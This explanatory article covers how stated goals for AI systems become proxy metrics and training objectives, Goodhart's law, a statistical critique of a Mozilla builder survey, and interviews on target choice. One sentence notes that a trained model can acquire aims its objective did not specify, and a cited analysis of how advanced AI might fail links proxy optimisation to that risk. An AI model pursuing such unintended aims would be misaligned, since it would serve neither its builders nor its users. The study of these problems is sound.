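# Stated goals and optimised metrics in AI systems: what builders report

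## Goals, metrics and training objectives

An artificial intelligence (AI) system usually has a stated goal, which is what the organisation behind it tells users, clients or its own staff that the system is for, such as helping people find videos they love. It usually also has a number that its builders (here, everyone who designs, trains, evaluates or deploys the system) try to raise or lower, such as the share of recommended videos that people watch. Builders need this number because they cannot train a machine-learning system directly on a goal like that. Training repeatedly adjusts the system to improve its score on some measure. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, a study for Mozilla with the consultancy Thoughtworks, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) asked builders directly whether a better score also serves the goal.

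### From the goal to the number

Several steps lie between the two descriptions, and people in the field often call most of them "metrics". The table separates these steps, using a video site as the example.

| Step | What it is | On a video site |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | What the organisation says the system is for | Help people find videos they love |
| Construct | The quality the goal refers to, which nobody can observe directly | How much a viewer values a video |
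| Proxy | An observable quantity that stands in for the construct | Whether the viewer watches |
| Target variable | The recorded outcome that a model learns to predict | The log entry "watched" or "not watched" |
| Training objective | The function that training raises or lowers | Error in the predicted chance of watching |
| Evaluation metric | The number by which builders compare finished models | Share of unseen log entries predicted correctly |
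| Business metric | The number by which the organisation judges the product | Hours watched, or advertising revenue |

Vague goals can cause problems from the start. An employer may want software that finds "good" employees, but as Passi and Barocas (2019) point out in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, the meaning of "good" is not self-evident. Fairness is a harder case, which Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call "essentially contested" because people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. Two teams that argue over which fairness formula to use may disagree about values, which data cannot settle. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) proposes defining the construct in words before anyone designs a score for it.

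Builders then replace the construct with something they can measure. Passi and Barocas's employer might choose sales figures, so that a "good" employee becomes the applicant with the highest predicted sales. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that wants to know who is creditworthy and predicts the probability of a missed payment. Health programmes have used the cost of a patient's care in place of the need for it. Social scientists judge such substitutions by their validity, meaning how well a measurement captures the intended construct, and Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree. In their example, income as a proxy for socioeconomic status distinguishes a chief executive from a barista but fails for an artist with a low income and a large fortune.

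Even a directly observable quantity, such as income, can be recorded incorrectly. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch finding about Universal Credit, the British benefits system, which measured a claimant's income over a rolling month. A person paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result.

Builders can also find it hard to notice a bad target variable, because the data they hold back for testing normally carry labels from the same source as the training data. Passi and Barocas observe that if arrests stand in for crimes in both sets, the test measures how well the model predicts arrests, and the model can pass it while being wrong about crime. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe a medical case in which researchers looked for the items in patients' records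 that best predicted a stroke. These included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a risk factor. The records held no direct observation of strokes, only billing codes for people who had gone to a doctor and had the tests, so the model had largely learned to recognise people who use a lot of health care.

After a target variable is chosen, someone has to decide how much each kind of mistake counts. The training objective might penalise one large error more than several medium ones, or a false alarm less than a miss. It also covers only the examples in the training data, whereas the builder cares about future cases. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the trained system does not fully satisfy even its learning objective, which was at best a proxy for the true goal. A trained model can also acquire aims that its training objective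 did not specify, which is a different problem from choosing the wrong objective.

Evaluation introduces another metric and another possible source of error. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluation metrics are not interchangeable because each penalises errors differently. If 10 scans in 1,000 show a tumour, a model that never reports one is 99% accurate but has no medical use. Liu and colleagues add that models with excellent offline results (on stored data, before release) may still fail once deployed. Online metrics, computed from live users' behaviour, reveal some of those failures, but metrics such as clicks and hours watched are also proxies.

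Finally, a business metric can diverge from the goal it is meant to measure. Thomas and Uminsky cite a case that did not involve AI. The American bank Wells Fargo used cross-selling (selling further products to existing customers) as its measure of lasting customer relationships. Under heavy pressure to raise the figure, employees opened 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without the customers' consent.

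### A worked example

In this invented example, a video site can recommend one of two videos. Of every 100 people shown video A, 60 watch it and 20 are glad they did. Of every 100 people shown video B, 40 watch it and 35 are glad they did. A recommender that maximises views picks A, which brings 20 more views per 100 people than B but 15 fewer satisfied viewers.

To put this generally, let M be the metric and G the value of the goal. The system picks the option with the highest M, and the cost of using M instead of G is:

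loss = G(best option) − G(option picked)

Here that is 35 − 20 = 15. The model has made no mistake. It may have predicted the 60 and the 40 perfectly, and a more accurate model would only pick A more reliably. Choosing between the two videos by coin toss would leave more viewers glad, 27.5 in 100 on average.

The loss is zero whenever the same option comes top on both counts, so a crude metric can be harmless. If 38 of A's 60 viewers had been glad, the site could have kept counting views without any loss. But a general tendency of M and G to rise together does not guarantee this. If we add a video C, which 10 people in 100 watch and 5 are glad they watched, the correlation between watching and gladness across the three videos becomes about 0.6. Many analysts would accept that as support for the metric, yet the recommender still picks A and the loss is still 15. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*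 (2026), an analysis of ways in which advanced AI might fail, makes the same point about proxies of every kind: a positive correlation does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target.

In practice, the site's logs contain the 60 and the 40 but not the 20 and the 35, which somebody would have to collect by asking viewers. Thomas and Uminsky quote a 2012 Google blog post that states the assumption used to fill this gap, which is that viewers watching more on YouTube "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found".

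### Goodhart's law

The example so far has assumed that the videos don't change. On a real site, people want their videos recommended, and they learn what gets a video recommended. Suppose the maker of A adds a misleading title and a cliffhanger, so that 80 people in 100 now watch and only 10 are glad they did. A's lead in watching has grown, and the loss has risen from 15 to 25. The metric now tracks the goal less well because the maker learned what was being measured.

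If the maker of B then copies the trick and gets 70 viewers, of whom 20 are glad, the formula gives a loss of only 10. The loss is smaller because the best available video has become worse, and the viewers who get A are no better off. A loss calculated over the existing options will understate the damage whenever the metric also affects the options themselves.

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, several central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had tracked it, and in most cases the relationship broke down once the measure became a target. Goodhart concluded in 1975 that a pattern in past data is likely to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

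*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. The makers of A and B illustrate the adversarial kind, in which other people game the proxy. The regressional kind can occur even when nobody games it. Because the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, selecting the top scorers includes some whose scores overstate how well they meet the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. In the extremal kind, hard optimisation leads to cases far outside the range in which the correlation was observed. In the causal kind, the metric and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other, so raising the metric does not change the goal. A site that starts the next video automatically would probably increase viewing in this way.

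*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models how creators game recommenders. Each creator decides how much to invest in quality and how much in gaming tricks. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less investment. Users like quality, dislike tricks, and do not watch if they expect to come away worse off, so a creator who uses tricks must offer enough quality to make them bearable. As a result, quality and trickery rise together in the model, and data from Twitter show the same pattern. The paper also proves that recommending by engagement can leave users worse off than recommending at random. Because creators respond to the rule, it can even produce less engagement than recommending by quality. These results show what can happen in a stylised market but not how often it happens, and Immorlica and colleagues concede that a platform often cannot observe quality well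 enough to rank by it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the metric as the goal plus a discrepancy, M = G + ξ, and ask what happens to G among the options with the highest M. The answer depends on how often ξ takes extreme values. If both G and ξ follow a bell curve, the correlation between M and G fades among the top options, but very slowly. If ξ has a heavy tail, so that huge discrepancies are uncommon but not negligible, the top options come to be those ranked highly because of a large ξ. More optimisation is then useless (a "weak" Goodhart effect) or harmful (a "strong" one). For heavy-tailed cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rule of thumb that, even with a correlation of 0.99 between metric and goal, it may be counterproductive to select more narrowly than the top 14%, and that selecting the top 1% safely takes a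 correlation of 0.99995. This should concern anyone who builds a recommender, because a large video site shows each visitor only a handful of videos out of millions.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. They identify a "benign" case, in which the metric stops being informative at high values but the goal keeps rising. This happens when the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed and the goal varies more. They also construct a case in which poor options have large discrepancies, as clickbait does, and the goal falls towards its minimum as the metric rises. Which case applies to a given system is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because, as Majka and El-Mhamdi note, nobody has access to either the goal or the discrepancy in real settings.

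### The case against metrics, and the reply

Thomas and Uminsky argue that reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI, not just a series of poor choices. They start from a textbook definition, in which a program learns if its performance at some task, as measured by a performance measure P, improves with experience. Learning in this sense requires a measure. In deep learning, the method behind most current AI, training consists of reducing a cost function, so the measure is the target by design. If measures become less reliable when they become targets, AI speeds up the process by optimising them efficiently.

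Thomas and Uminsky's evidence consists mostly of cases. When England's health service set a target for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled operations to free up staff, kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Officially, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey of patients the figure was 69%. Software that grades essays by features such as sentence length and vocabulary gives good marks to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. These cases show that the mechanism is real and can do serious harm. But Thomas and Uminsky chose them because something had gone wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how many metrics work without problems.

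One reply to criticism of metrics is that systems cannot be trained or compared without some measure. A builder who refused to write down a metric would still choose between models, but on a hunch that outsiders could not inspect. Thomas and Uminsky accept much of this. They write that it is "impossible to simply oppose metrics" and recommend using several, together with qualitative accounts and the involvement of the people a system affects. *Building less-flawed metrics* similarly recommends that, when a problem is hard to measure, people start by considering what the metrics are for before abandoning them.

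Using a slate of metrics is good advice for evaluation, where people can look at several figures and argue about them. It helps less with training, which usually requires combining the metrics into one function, so somebody has to set the weights. If a builder at the video site added a survey of how glad viewers were to the log of views, they would still have to decide how many views one glad viewer is worth.

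### A poor measure or an unstated purpose

Sometimes a system's metric differs from its stated goal because the organisation wants something other than what it says. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky give the example of a pricing system for rented property, which its makers might advertise as finding prices that reflect market conditions when it in fact maximises the owners' profit. The metric may fit the real purpose perfectly, but the public description leaves that purpose out.

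Financial aid at American colleges is a less clear case. Passi and Barocas describe "financial-aid leveraging", in which a university predicts how large a discount would sway each applicant. A $20,000 scholarship that would cover full tuition for one needy student can be split into four discounts for wealthier students, who pay the rest of their fees and bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. Even an excellent prediction may depart from the university's goal if that goal was to help students afford college rather than to raise revenue, and people on the same campus might disagree about which it was.

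Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky hold that a system's true purpose is encoded in its metrics. This is right about what the system will do, but a metric is weaker evidence of what anyone intended. A company might build a recommender that maximises watching because it sincerely believes people like what they watch, or because it sells advertising by the hour and finds it convenient to talk about what viewers love. The metric would be the same in both cases. If somebody showed the company the 15 lost viewers, a sincere company would have a reason to change the metric, while the other would have a reason to keep quiet. Better measurement therefore helps only in the first case, and the second requires disclosure or some pressure on the company to change its purpose.

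### Knowing the metric, trusting it, and being right

Three claims are easily confused: that builders know which metric their system optimises, that they think it fits the stated goal, and that it does fit. An engineer at the video site can confirm from the code that the system maximises watching, and may also believe that people watch what they love. Neither the knowledge nor the belief has any bearing on whether 20 or 35 in 100 viewers were glad they watched.

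Asking builders is a reasonable way to learn what they know and believe, with the usual caution about self-reported competence. Their answers can be ambiguous, because "the metric" could mean the training objective, the evaluation metric or the business metric, and a person who knows one may never have seen another. Checking whether a metric fits the goal requires measuring the goal independently of the metric, for instance by asking viewers whether they were glad they watched a video. Builders' doubts need this check as much as their confidence does, since a proxy that seems very poor in theory may still rank the right video first.

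## The survey that asked builders whether metric and goal match

Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky mainly studied how organisations explain their AI systems to the people who buy them, use them or are affected by their decisions. They also asked builders two questions about metrics, because they regard the metric as part of what an outsider needs to know. Of the 24 people who answered the first, 92% said they understood which metric their system optimised. Of the 25 who answered the second, 68% thought the metric matched the system's stated goal. The remaining 32% thought the two differed, or doubted for some other reason that the metric was appropriate.

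The survey doesn't establish that a third of builders in general doubt their metrics. The result depends on who the 25 respondents were, how they understood the question and how much they could see of their own systems.

### Who took part

All 52 survey participants worked on AI transparency inside an organisation. They included nine software engineers, nine machine-learning engineers, nine data scientists and five developers. The other 20 included product managers, designers, testers, internal auditors and researchers. Most participants built systems for government, public services, health care or finance, and the most common kinds of system processed language or made forecasts. The researchers also interviewed seven builders.

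Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky sought out participants rather than drawing them at random from a list of builders. They searched LinkedIn, Twitter, GitHub and Slack channels for people who described themselves as active in AI transparency or assessment. They also asked AI ethics circles and machine-learning experts for names, and approached startups that sell transparency as a service. The lead author, signing as Molavi, posted a call titled *Mozilla research survey on AI Transparency Best Practices* on the European AI Alliance, a forum run by the European Commission, and asked readers to pass the survey on to their peers. In a comment under the post, Molavi called the intended participants a "niche audience".

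The call set a deadline of 18 February, and the comments under it are from 3 and 8 February 2022. If the survey closed at about that time, people answered it nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and a year before the results came out. Most respondents probably had a system with one fixed use in mind, since only about 8% of the models in the survey were for multiple uses.

The survey's opening page, headed *AI Transparency*, gave a definition of transparency that included understanding what a system "is optimized for". It also told participants that the survey would take roughly 15 minutes. Only 19 people finished the survey, which had 48 questions. Keeping to 15 minutes would have left less than 20 seconds per question on average, and some questions asked participants to rank a dozen items or write an answer in their own words.

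### Why some builders doubted their metric

Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky report two respondents' reasons. One thought that even a system performing at its peak could do well on its metrics without giving end users the best result. More data or longer training can help a model that performs badly, but they wouldn't solve this problem, which the respondent expected to remain even with a perfect score, as it does on the invented video site.

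The other respondent reported that a general metric did not account for vulnerable groups, which left room for bias and drift (a change in live data after release that makes a model less accurate). An overall average can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose a system serves 1,000 people, of whom 100 belong to a vulnerable group. Model X is right for 95% of the majority and 60% of the group, or 915 people in all. Model Y is right for 93% of the majority and 77% of the group, or 914 people in all. X has the higher overall accuracy, although Y serves the group far better. If X's accuracy for the group later fell from 60% to 50%, its overall accuracy would fall by only one percentage point, which the team might well mistake for noise.

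In such a case, overall accuracy matches the stated goal if the organisation said it wanted to be right as often as possible, but not if it said it wanted to serve everyone equally well. The second respondent may have seen no mismatch with the stated goal and still thought the metric was a bad one.

In the interviews, builders said that choosing a metric requires understanding both the model's behaviour and the problem in its particular setting, then finding a metric that suits them. At least one survey participant used river levels from 335 sites in Scotland, which can illustrate this. Average error is an obvious metric for forecasting river levels, and it might work well for managing a reservoir, but it would be a poor choice for flood warnings because floods are rare. Missing two flood days by a metre each would add only about half a centimetre to a model's average daily error over a year.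 The river data do not show what the forecast is for, so they are not enough on their own to choose a metric.

Matching a metric to its setting also takes a mix of knowledge that one person seldom has. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky mention technical expertise, business objectives and even psychology. Their example is online advertising, where builders commonly assume that people who click on an advert find it useful. An engineer can confirm that a model raises clicks, but it may take somebody with other training to point out that people also click on sensational or deceptive adverts. A system that optimises hard for clicks then spreads more deceptive ones, as we would expect from Goodhart's law. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky write that developers can very easily select metrics that "seem good enough", and that they often do not consider the full consequences.

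This is plausible, but it is partly the researchers' own view. They do not report how many of the seven interviewees raised the difficulty, and they do not mark where the interviews end and their own commentary begins. The advertising example seems to be commentary, since they support it with general references and not with any builder's experience.

Some of the other answers concern whether builders can notice a bad metric. One interviewee said builders know little about what happens to their models in production, including whether the models show drift or bias and which segments of the data they handle worst. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky add that researchers often have no access to monitoring data from live systems. Builders without this information can compare the metric with the goal in theory but can't check whether the two match in production.

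The data can also hide a mismatch. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky describe a case in which builders count the people who have a disease by counting hospital diagnoses, which misses communities less likely to seek care. Of the 22 participants who answered the question, 86% said they knew where their training and test data came from. But about a third of participants used data from third parties, and one described the choice of open datasets as "whatever is available". These builders may know where a dataset came from but have had no say in how others recorded the outcome their model predicts.

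Knowing the metric also does not show how a model achieves its score. To check what a model has learned, builders can use explainability tools, which are programs designed to show why it produced a given output. Although 92% of respondents expressed confidence about their metric, none of the 19 people who answered a question about these tools fully trusted them, and 12 distrusted them outright.

### How much chance could change the figures

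Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky published percentages for the metric questions, which correspond to 22 of 24 people (92%), 17 of 25 (68%) and 8 of 25 (32%). In a group of 25, one person's answer changes the result by four percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true share in about 95 of every 100 random samples. The version named after the statistician Edwin Wilson suits small samples. If p is the observed share, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96, its two limits are:

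( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For the eight doubters, p is 0.32 and n is 25. This gives a centre of 0.344 and a margin of 0.172, so the interval runs from 17% to 52%. The formula that most textbooks teach first, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly with so few answers. For 22 people out of 24, it would put the upper limit above 100%.

The table gives Wilson intervals for the metric questions and for three others that bear on them.

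| Answer | People | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands which metric the system optimises | 22 of 24 | 92% | 74–98% |
| Metric and stated goal match | 17 of 25 | 68% | 48–83% |
| Metric and goal differ, or the metric is doubtful | 8 of 25 | 32% | 17–52% |
| Knows the source of training and test data | 19 of 22 | 86% | 67–95% |
| Has veto power over AI decisions | 31 of 52 | 60% | 46–72% |
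| Described a current way of informing watchdogs | 0 of 26 | 0% | 0–13% |

Even if the 25 had been a random sample, the true share of doubters among builders could plausibly be anywhere from one in six to slightly more than half.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for how the researchers recruited people. Its calculation assumes a random sample of independent participants. These participants volunteered, and some may have been colleagues on the same system, since Molavi had asked people to share the survey with peers. Colleagues would tend to give similar answers, so if some took part, the 25 answers contain less information than 25 independent ones would, and the interval is too narrow.

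It also leaves out the 27 of 52 participants who did not answer the question about metric and goal. If all 27 were content with their metrics, 8 of the 52 had doubts, or 15%. If all 27 had doubts, the share was 35 of 52, or 67%. Both extremes are unlikely, but Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky published nothing about the 27 that would narrow the range. The same calculation for understanding the metric gives 42% to 96%. The 15% is still a useful minimum for the people who took part, because it holds whatever the 27 thought.

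### Which way the flaws push

Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky call their study exploratory and say it cannot represent builders as a whole, but we can still ask which way its results are likely to err.

The 92% is probably too high for builders in general. Most respondents spent between 20% and 50% of their working time on transparency, so they were more likely than their colleagues to know what their system optimises. They had also read on the opening page that anyone with experience of transparency techniques was "the right person" to take part, which made it awkward to admit not knowing their own metric. People who did not know may have skipped the question or already abandoned the survey.

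The 92% also rests on self-assessment. The study includes no check of whether respondents were right, such as asking them to name the metric. A product manager thinking of revenue and an engineer thinking of prediction error would both have counted as understanding the metric, even if they worked on the same system. No flaw of similar size seems to lower the figure.

The 32% is harder to interpret. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky combine people who felt that metric and goal differ with people who otherwise doubted that the metric was appropriate, so the share who saw an outright mismatch is at most 32% and may be much smaller. If four of the eight people in this group only had doubts, it was 16%. The web edition of the study gives neither the wording of the question nor the answer options, so it is unclear whether participants could choose between "differs" and "doubtful" or whether the researchers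 combined the two afterwards. It also gives no figure for people who did not know. The 68% and the 32% add up to everyone who answered, so anyone undecided must have skipped the question or been counted in one of the two groups.

The recruitment could have pushed the 32% either way. People in AI ethics circles and transparency startups who look for faults in AI systems, out of conviction or for a living, may have more doubts than the average builder. But an organisation with someone working on transparency probably chooses its metrics more carefully than most, which would leave its staff less to doubt. The mention of optimisation on the opening page may have made some participants more critical. Others may have defended their own work, although the survey's anonymity should have reduced that.

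A more serious problem is that some builders have no data from live use. They have no particular reason to question a metric that looks sensible, and with 20 seconds to answer, they will probably say that it matches the goal. This lowers the number of builders who report doubts, even though just as many metrics are bad. None of these problems can be used to calculate a corrected figure. A larger survey with the same recruitment would only narrow the interval, and the share might still be wrong in the same way.

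Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky did not publish how the answers to the two questions overlap, but the totals set some limits. Only 24 people said whether they understood their metric, while 25 judged whether it matched the goal, so at least one person answered the second question without answering the first. If the other 24 answered both, then at most three of the 25 had not claimed to understand their metric: the one who skipped that question and the two who did not answer yes. In that case, at least five of the eight people who doubted the match, a majority, had claimed to understand their metric.

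The study had 52 participants, yet Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky report that 55 people answered an earlier question about data. They may have removed three responses later, or the number may be a mistake. If the 25 were wrong by three in either direction, the eight doubters would be 29% or 36% rather than 32%, a much smaller change than chance could produce.

Most of these qualifications are missing from the publicity. In the Thoughtworks press release *Mozilla Study Reveals AI Transparency is Rarely Prioritized Among Tech Builders*, McCrosky says that about one-third of the respondents doubted whether their metrics were appropriate. The release gives the number of participants as 59, so a reader would reasonably take one-third to mean about 20 people, but the actual number was eight. McCrosky adds that the finding helps explain why AI systems discriminate, amplify misinformation and possibly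 threaten their users' mental health. The survey cannot support that explanation because it did not measure how the respondents' systems affected anyone. Thoughtworks also says the respondents came from seven countries, but only nine of them gave a location.

### What a builder with doubts could do

Noticing a bad metric does not help much if the person who notices cannot change it. Of the 52 participants, 31 said they had veto power over AI decisions, while the other 21 could only support and advise. One respondent could raise concerns, but further checks and approvals could override any recommendation. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky treat 31 as a low number. It may equally reflect an unusually influential group, since a junior engineer in a large company is unlikely to have a veto. Veto power may also have raised the share who reported a match, because people have a reason to think well of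 a metric they could have blocked but did not.

Commercial interests also limit what builders can change. One interviewee reported that management put business first and would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory. Builders described workplaces where people could discuss ethics, but the discussion could not lead to a decision that hurt the business. In such a company, a builder could propose a more suitable metric and still have to keep the old one because switching would reduce revenue. A mismatch between metric and goal can therefore persist for years after builders have noticed it.

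The builders' priorities may also have made mismatches easier to overlook. Thoughtworks reports that when 48 participants ranked 12 motives for working on transparency, "accuracy and target goal achievement" came first. If this was a single item on the list, as the wording suggests, it combined accuracy and goal achievement, which the metric questions were meant to separate.

Of 16 participants who answered a question about involving others, 15 said they involve end users in design, testing and development. Their teams could check whether metric and goal match by asking users whether the system helped them and comparing the answers with the metric. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky do not report whether any team did this. Only about 7 of 15 participants said they had internally discussed or assessed how their system affects individuals and society.

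Builders rarely share the metric, so people outside the team could hardly compare it with the goal. When 26 participants described what their clients and expert users receive, they mentioned reports on earlier decisions, breakdowns of a decision by factor, information about similar cases, descriptions of the data, details of the system's architecture and access to raw data. A client could use these to examine individual outputs at length without learning what the builders had optimised. A metric chosen for one purpose may not fit another, yet 10 of the 14 participants who answered a question about using a system for a new purpose said that they gave clients and users no information about the conditions for doing so, or only planned to provide it.

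Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky also asked about informing regulators and watchdogs, including journalists and non-governmental organisations, of metrics, justifications and limitations. None of the 26 participants in this part described any current way of informing watchdogs. This is weaker evidence than an explicit "no", since some participants may not deal with such requests. But the participants worked on transparency, so they should have been more likely than other builders to have such arrangements to describe.

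Some participants had reasons for keeping quiet. One worked on fraud detection and did not want to show fraudsters how the system catches them. Another feared that more openness would help people write malware that evades detection, and others worried about intellectual property. The concern about fraud applies fairly strongly to metrics, because the information a critic needs to judge a metric also helps anyone who wants to game it. The concern is much weaker for the many systems that nobody has a reason to game, such as a forecast of river levels.

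### Later surveys

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the two metric questions. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky announced that their next project would cover transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act and labels for AI-generated content.

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later survey. It questioned 250 users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers between October 2025 and April 2026. Participants rated the importance of 13 transparency features and reported whether an AI tool they used provided each one. Smith and colleagues put both results on a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted availability from importance. The average gap was 17 points for builders and 35 for users. When asked how well current transparency practices reflect their needs, 53% of builders and 28% of users answered "very well".

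This survey is not a replication, because its 13 features include source citations, confidence indicators, training data and independent audits, but not the metric that a system optimises. The closest features are benchmarks and public documentation of how developers built the system, but a model's benchmark scores need not reveal what its training rewarded. The survey also treats builders mainly as people who receive information about AI tools. In one scenario, they were choosing a model for a customer-service chatbot and had to pick the three kinds of transparency that would help most. Explanations of answers were the most common choice, picked by 55%, while 19% picked reports comparing the model with others. The training objective was not on the list, so the result is not evidence that builders do not care about it.

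Smith and colleagues surveyed 94 builders but did not ask whether metric and goal match. If they had, the margin of error for a share near one-third would have been about nine points either way, compared with 17 points in the earlier study. There would still have been similar doubts about selection, because they recruited people through a paid online platform and their own professional networks. A repeat of the Mozilla survey would gain more from better questions than from more participants. It would need to ask respondents to name the metric they had in mind and offer "differs", "doubtful" and "don't know" as separate answers.

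## Interviews on how a goal becomes a prediction target

A questionnaire is a poor way to learn how a team chose a metric, though it can record that a builder doubts the metric, as 32% of respondents did in the Mozilla survey. Other researchers have asked builders to recount whole projects, and one took a job on a data science team and watched colleagues choose the metric. Most of this research concerns predictive models, particularly how their builders picked the target variable, such as whether a patient returns to hospital.

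### What data scientists weigh

For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists between September and December 2023, eight in education and seven in health care. For the first 30 to 40 minutes, participants described a predictive model they had built or evaluated. The interviewer asked whether they had ever felt unsure about the target variable, how their team had picked it and how they knew it was the right one.

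Participants then worked on a hypothetical task, so the study did not depend entirely on their memories. Those in health care imagined a model that would help an emergency department find the patients with the highest "medical acuity", or severity of illness. They could train it to predict admission to hospital, a return visit within three days, death in hospital, a 12-hour stay or a move to intensive care within 12 hours. Those in education imagined a model that would identify high-school students at academic risk, and could train it to predict dropping out, low final-year grades, suspension or expulsion, or course completion.

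Participants first said which outcomes seemed better or worse, and reconsidered after seeing how accurately models predicted each one. One participant objected to length of stay as a target because patients may wait 12 hours in a crowded or understaffed department, however ill they are. Guerdan and colleagues revised the scenario and the charts between interviews, so the task is better evidence of how people reasoned than of which outcomes data scientists prefer.

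From the interviews, Guerdan and colleagues derived five criteria that participants applied to a target variable.

| Criterion | Meaning | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | How well the target captures the construct | Does a long stay in an emergency department reflect how ill a patient is? |
| Predictability | How closely a model's predictions match the recorded outcomes | One participant required a score of at least 0.7 before going on with a project |
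| Simplicity | How easy the target and the model are to explain and maintain | An essay-scoring team gave up a model with several targets because it made the code less reliable |
| Portability | How easily the target transfers to other places and institutions | A veterinary data scientist used coarse health records so that the model would work in different clinics |
| Resource requirements | What the organisation must spend to obtain and maintain the target | A tutoring company worked with the few test scores it had and did not test pupils more often |

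Participants did not hold all five equally firmly. They often relaxed validity to make a project simpler or cheaper, but several had a fixed minimum for predictability. The 0.7 in the table is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. A 0.7 cut-off would reject a target that captures academic risk well but scores 0.68, and accept one that captures it badly but scores 0.80. Guerdan and colleagues think participants were stricter about predictability because a single number can express it, whereas judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

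Participants did check validity, though often without using the term. One compared a disease's prevalence in diagnostic codes with its expected prevalence. The head of the essay-scoring team printed out essays and asked former teachers to explain the marks. Another participant tested in a field study whether a model that highlighted "clinically relevant" records saved clinicians time. Respondents in the Mozilla survey who said that metric and goal matched may or may not have done similar checks.

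These 15 people were probably more careful than most. Guerdan and colleagues recruited them through their own professional networks, and participants had to have training or work experience in health care or education. Participants also chose which projects to mention and knew how those projects had ended, which can make an early guess look like a considered choice. The interviews are therefore good evidence that certain trade-offs occur, but not of how often they occur.

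### Five ways to change a target

When a target failed one of the criteria, participants usually changed it and tried again. Guerdan and colleagues group these changes into five strategies.

"Piggybacking" means adopting a target or metric from earlier work on a similar problem. One participant who was building a model for university admissions suggested predicting whether a student's college average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had done so. Following a precedent saves time and makes results comparable, but the earlier team may have had a different goal. The essay-scoring team, which marked essays from one to six, adopted its field's standard metric, quadratic weighted kappa. It measures agreement between two sets of marks and penalises large disagreements much more heavily than small ones. The resulting model almost never awarded a six. If one essay in 100 deserves a six, marking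 it as a five barely affects overall agreement. But the head of the team said that some students would write 30 or even 60 attempts to get a perfect score. The team switched to a metric that balanced accuracy against some chance of a top mark.

A team is "refining" when it keeps its outcome but adjusts how it defines that outcome in the data. The veterinary data scientist needed a rule for deciding which animals in the records had a given disease, because animal medicine has no classification as mature as the one for human patients. A vet helped find animals the rule had misclassified, and the data scientist amended the rule, for instance by adding a condition about white blood cells. They repeated this 20 to 30 times and accepted an error rate of about 10%. Refining tends to improve validity because an expert compares the labels with real cases each time.

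"Composing" combines several outcomes into one target. A research scientist wanted to measure the academic work ethic of first-year college students and reasoned that a hard-working student gets better grades than their test scores would suggest:

work ethic = actual grade average − grade average predicted from test scores

In an invented example, a student with a predicted average of 3.4 and an actual average of 2.9 scores −0.5. The scientist, who taught a first-year class, noticed that students with low scores were more willing to copy homework. The scores also closely matched which students stayed and graduated. These checks are encouraging, but the formula counts every shortfall in grades as poor work ethic, even one caused by illness or a night job. Ill or overworked students are also more likely to leave college, so the graduation data can't distinguish these causes from laziness.

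Composing a target from several outcomes can also make it hard to defend to colleagues. Another participant built a model that inferred student engagement from several outcomes. When it indicated that a new feature had not improved engagement, the engineers and product managers questioned the model. The participant found it easier to justify a single outcome that they regarded as "hard data", but accepted that the combined measure had advantages in validity.

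Two participants used "bridging", which means predicting an outcome that is plentiful and easy to collect, and checking it against one that is harder to collect and available for only some cases. The data scientist at the tutoring company wanted to know whether rewritten maths lessons helped poor readers, but only a small fraction of schools supplied reading-test scores. A paper had suggested that performance on an early lesson reflected reading ability. The team trained a model to predict test scores from pupils' activity in that lesson, checked it where real scores existed and then used it for other pupils. Bridging has the most direct built-in check on validity of the five strategies, but it still assumes that the schools with scores resemble those without.

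The remaining strategy, "swapping", replaces one outcome with another.

### From heart disease to kidney disease

A university researcher whom Guerdan and colleagues call P10 was developing a model to predict health complications in people with diabetes. "Complications" covers many conditions, so P10 needed a specific outcome and began with cardiovascular disease, following earlier academic work. The proxy was defensible, but it left out every complication that does not involve the heart or blood vessels.

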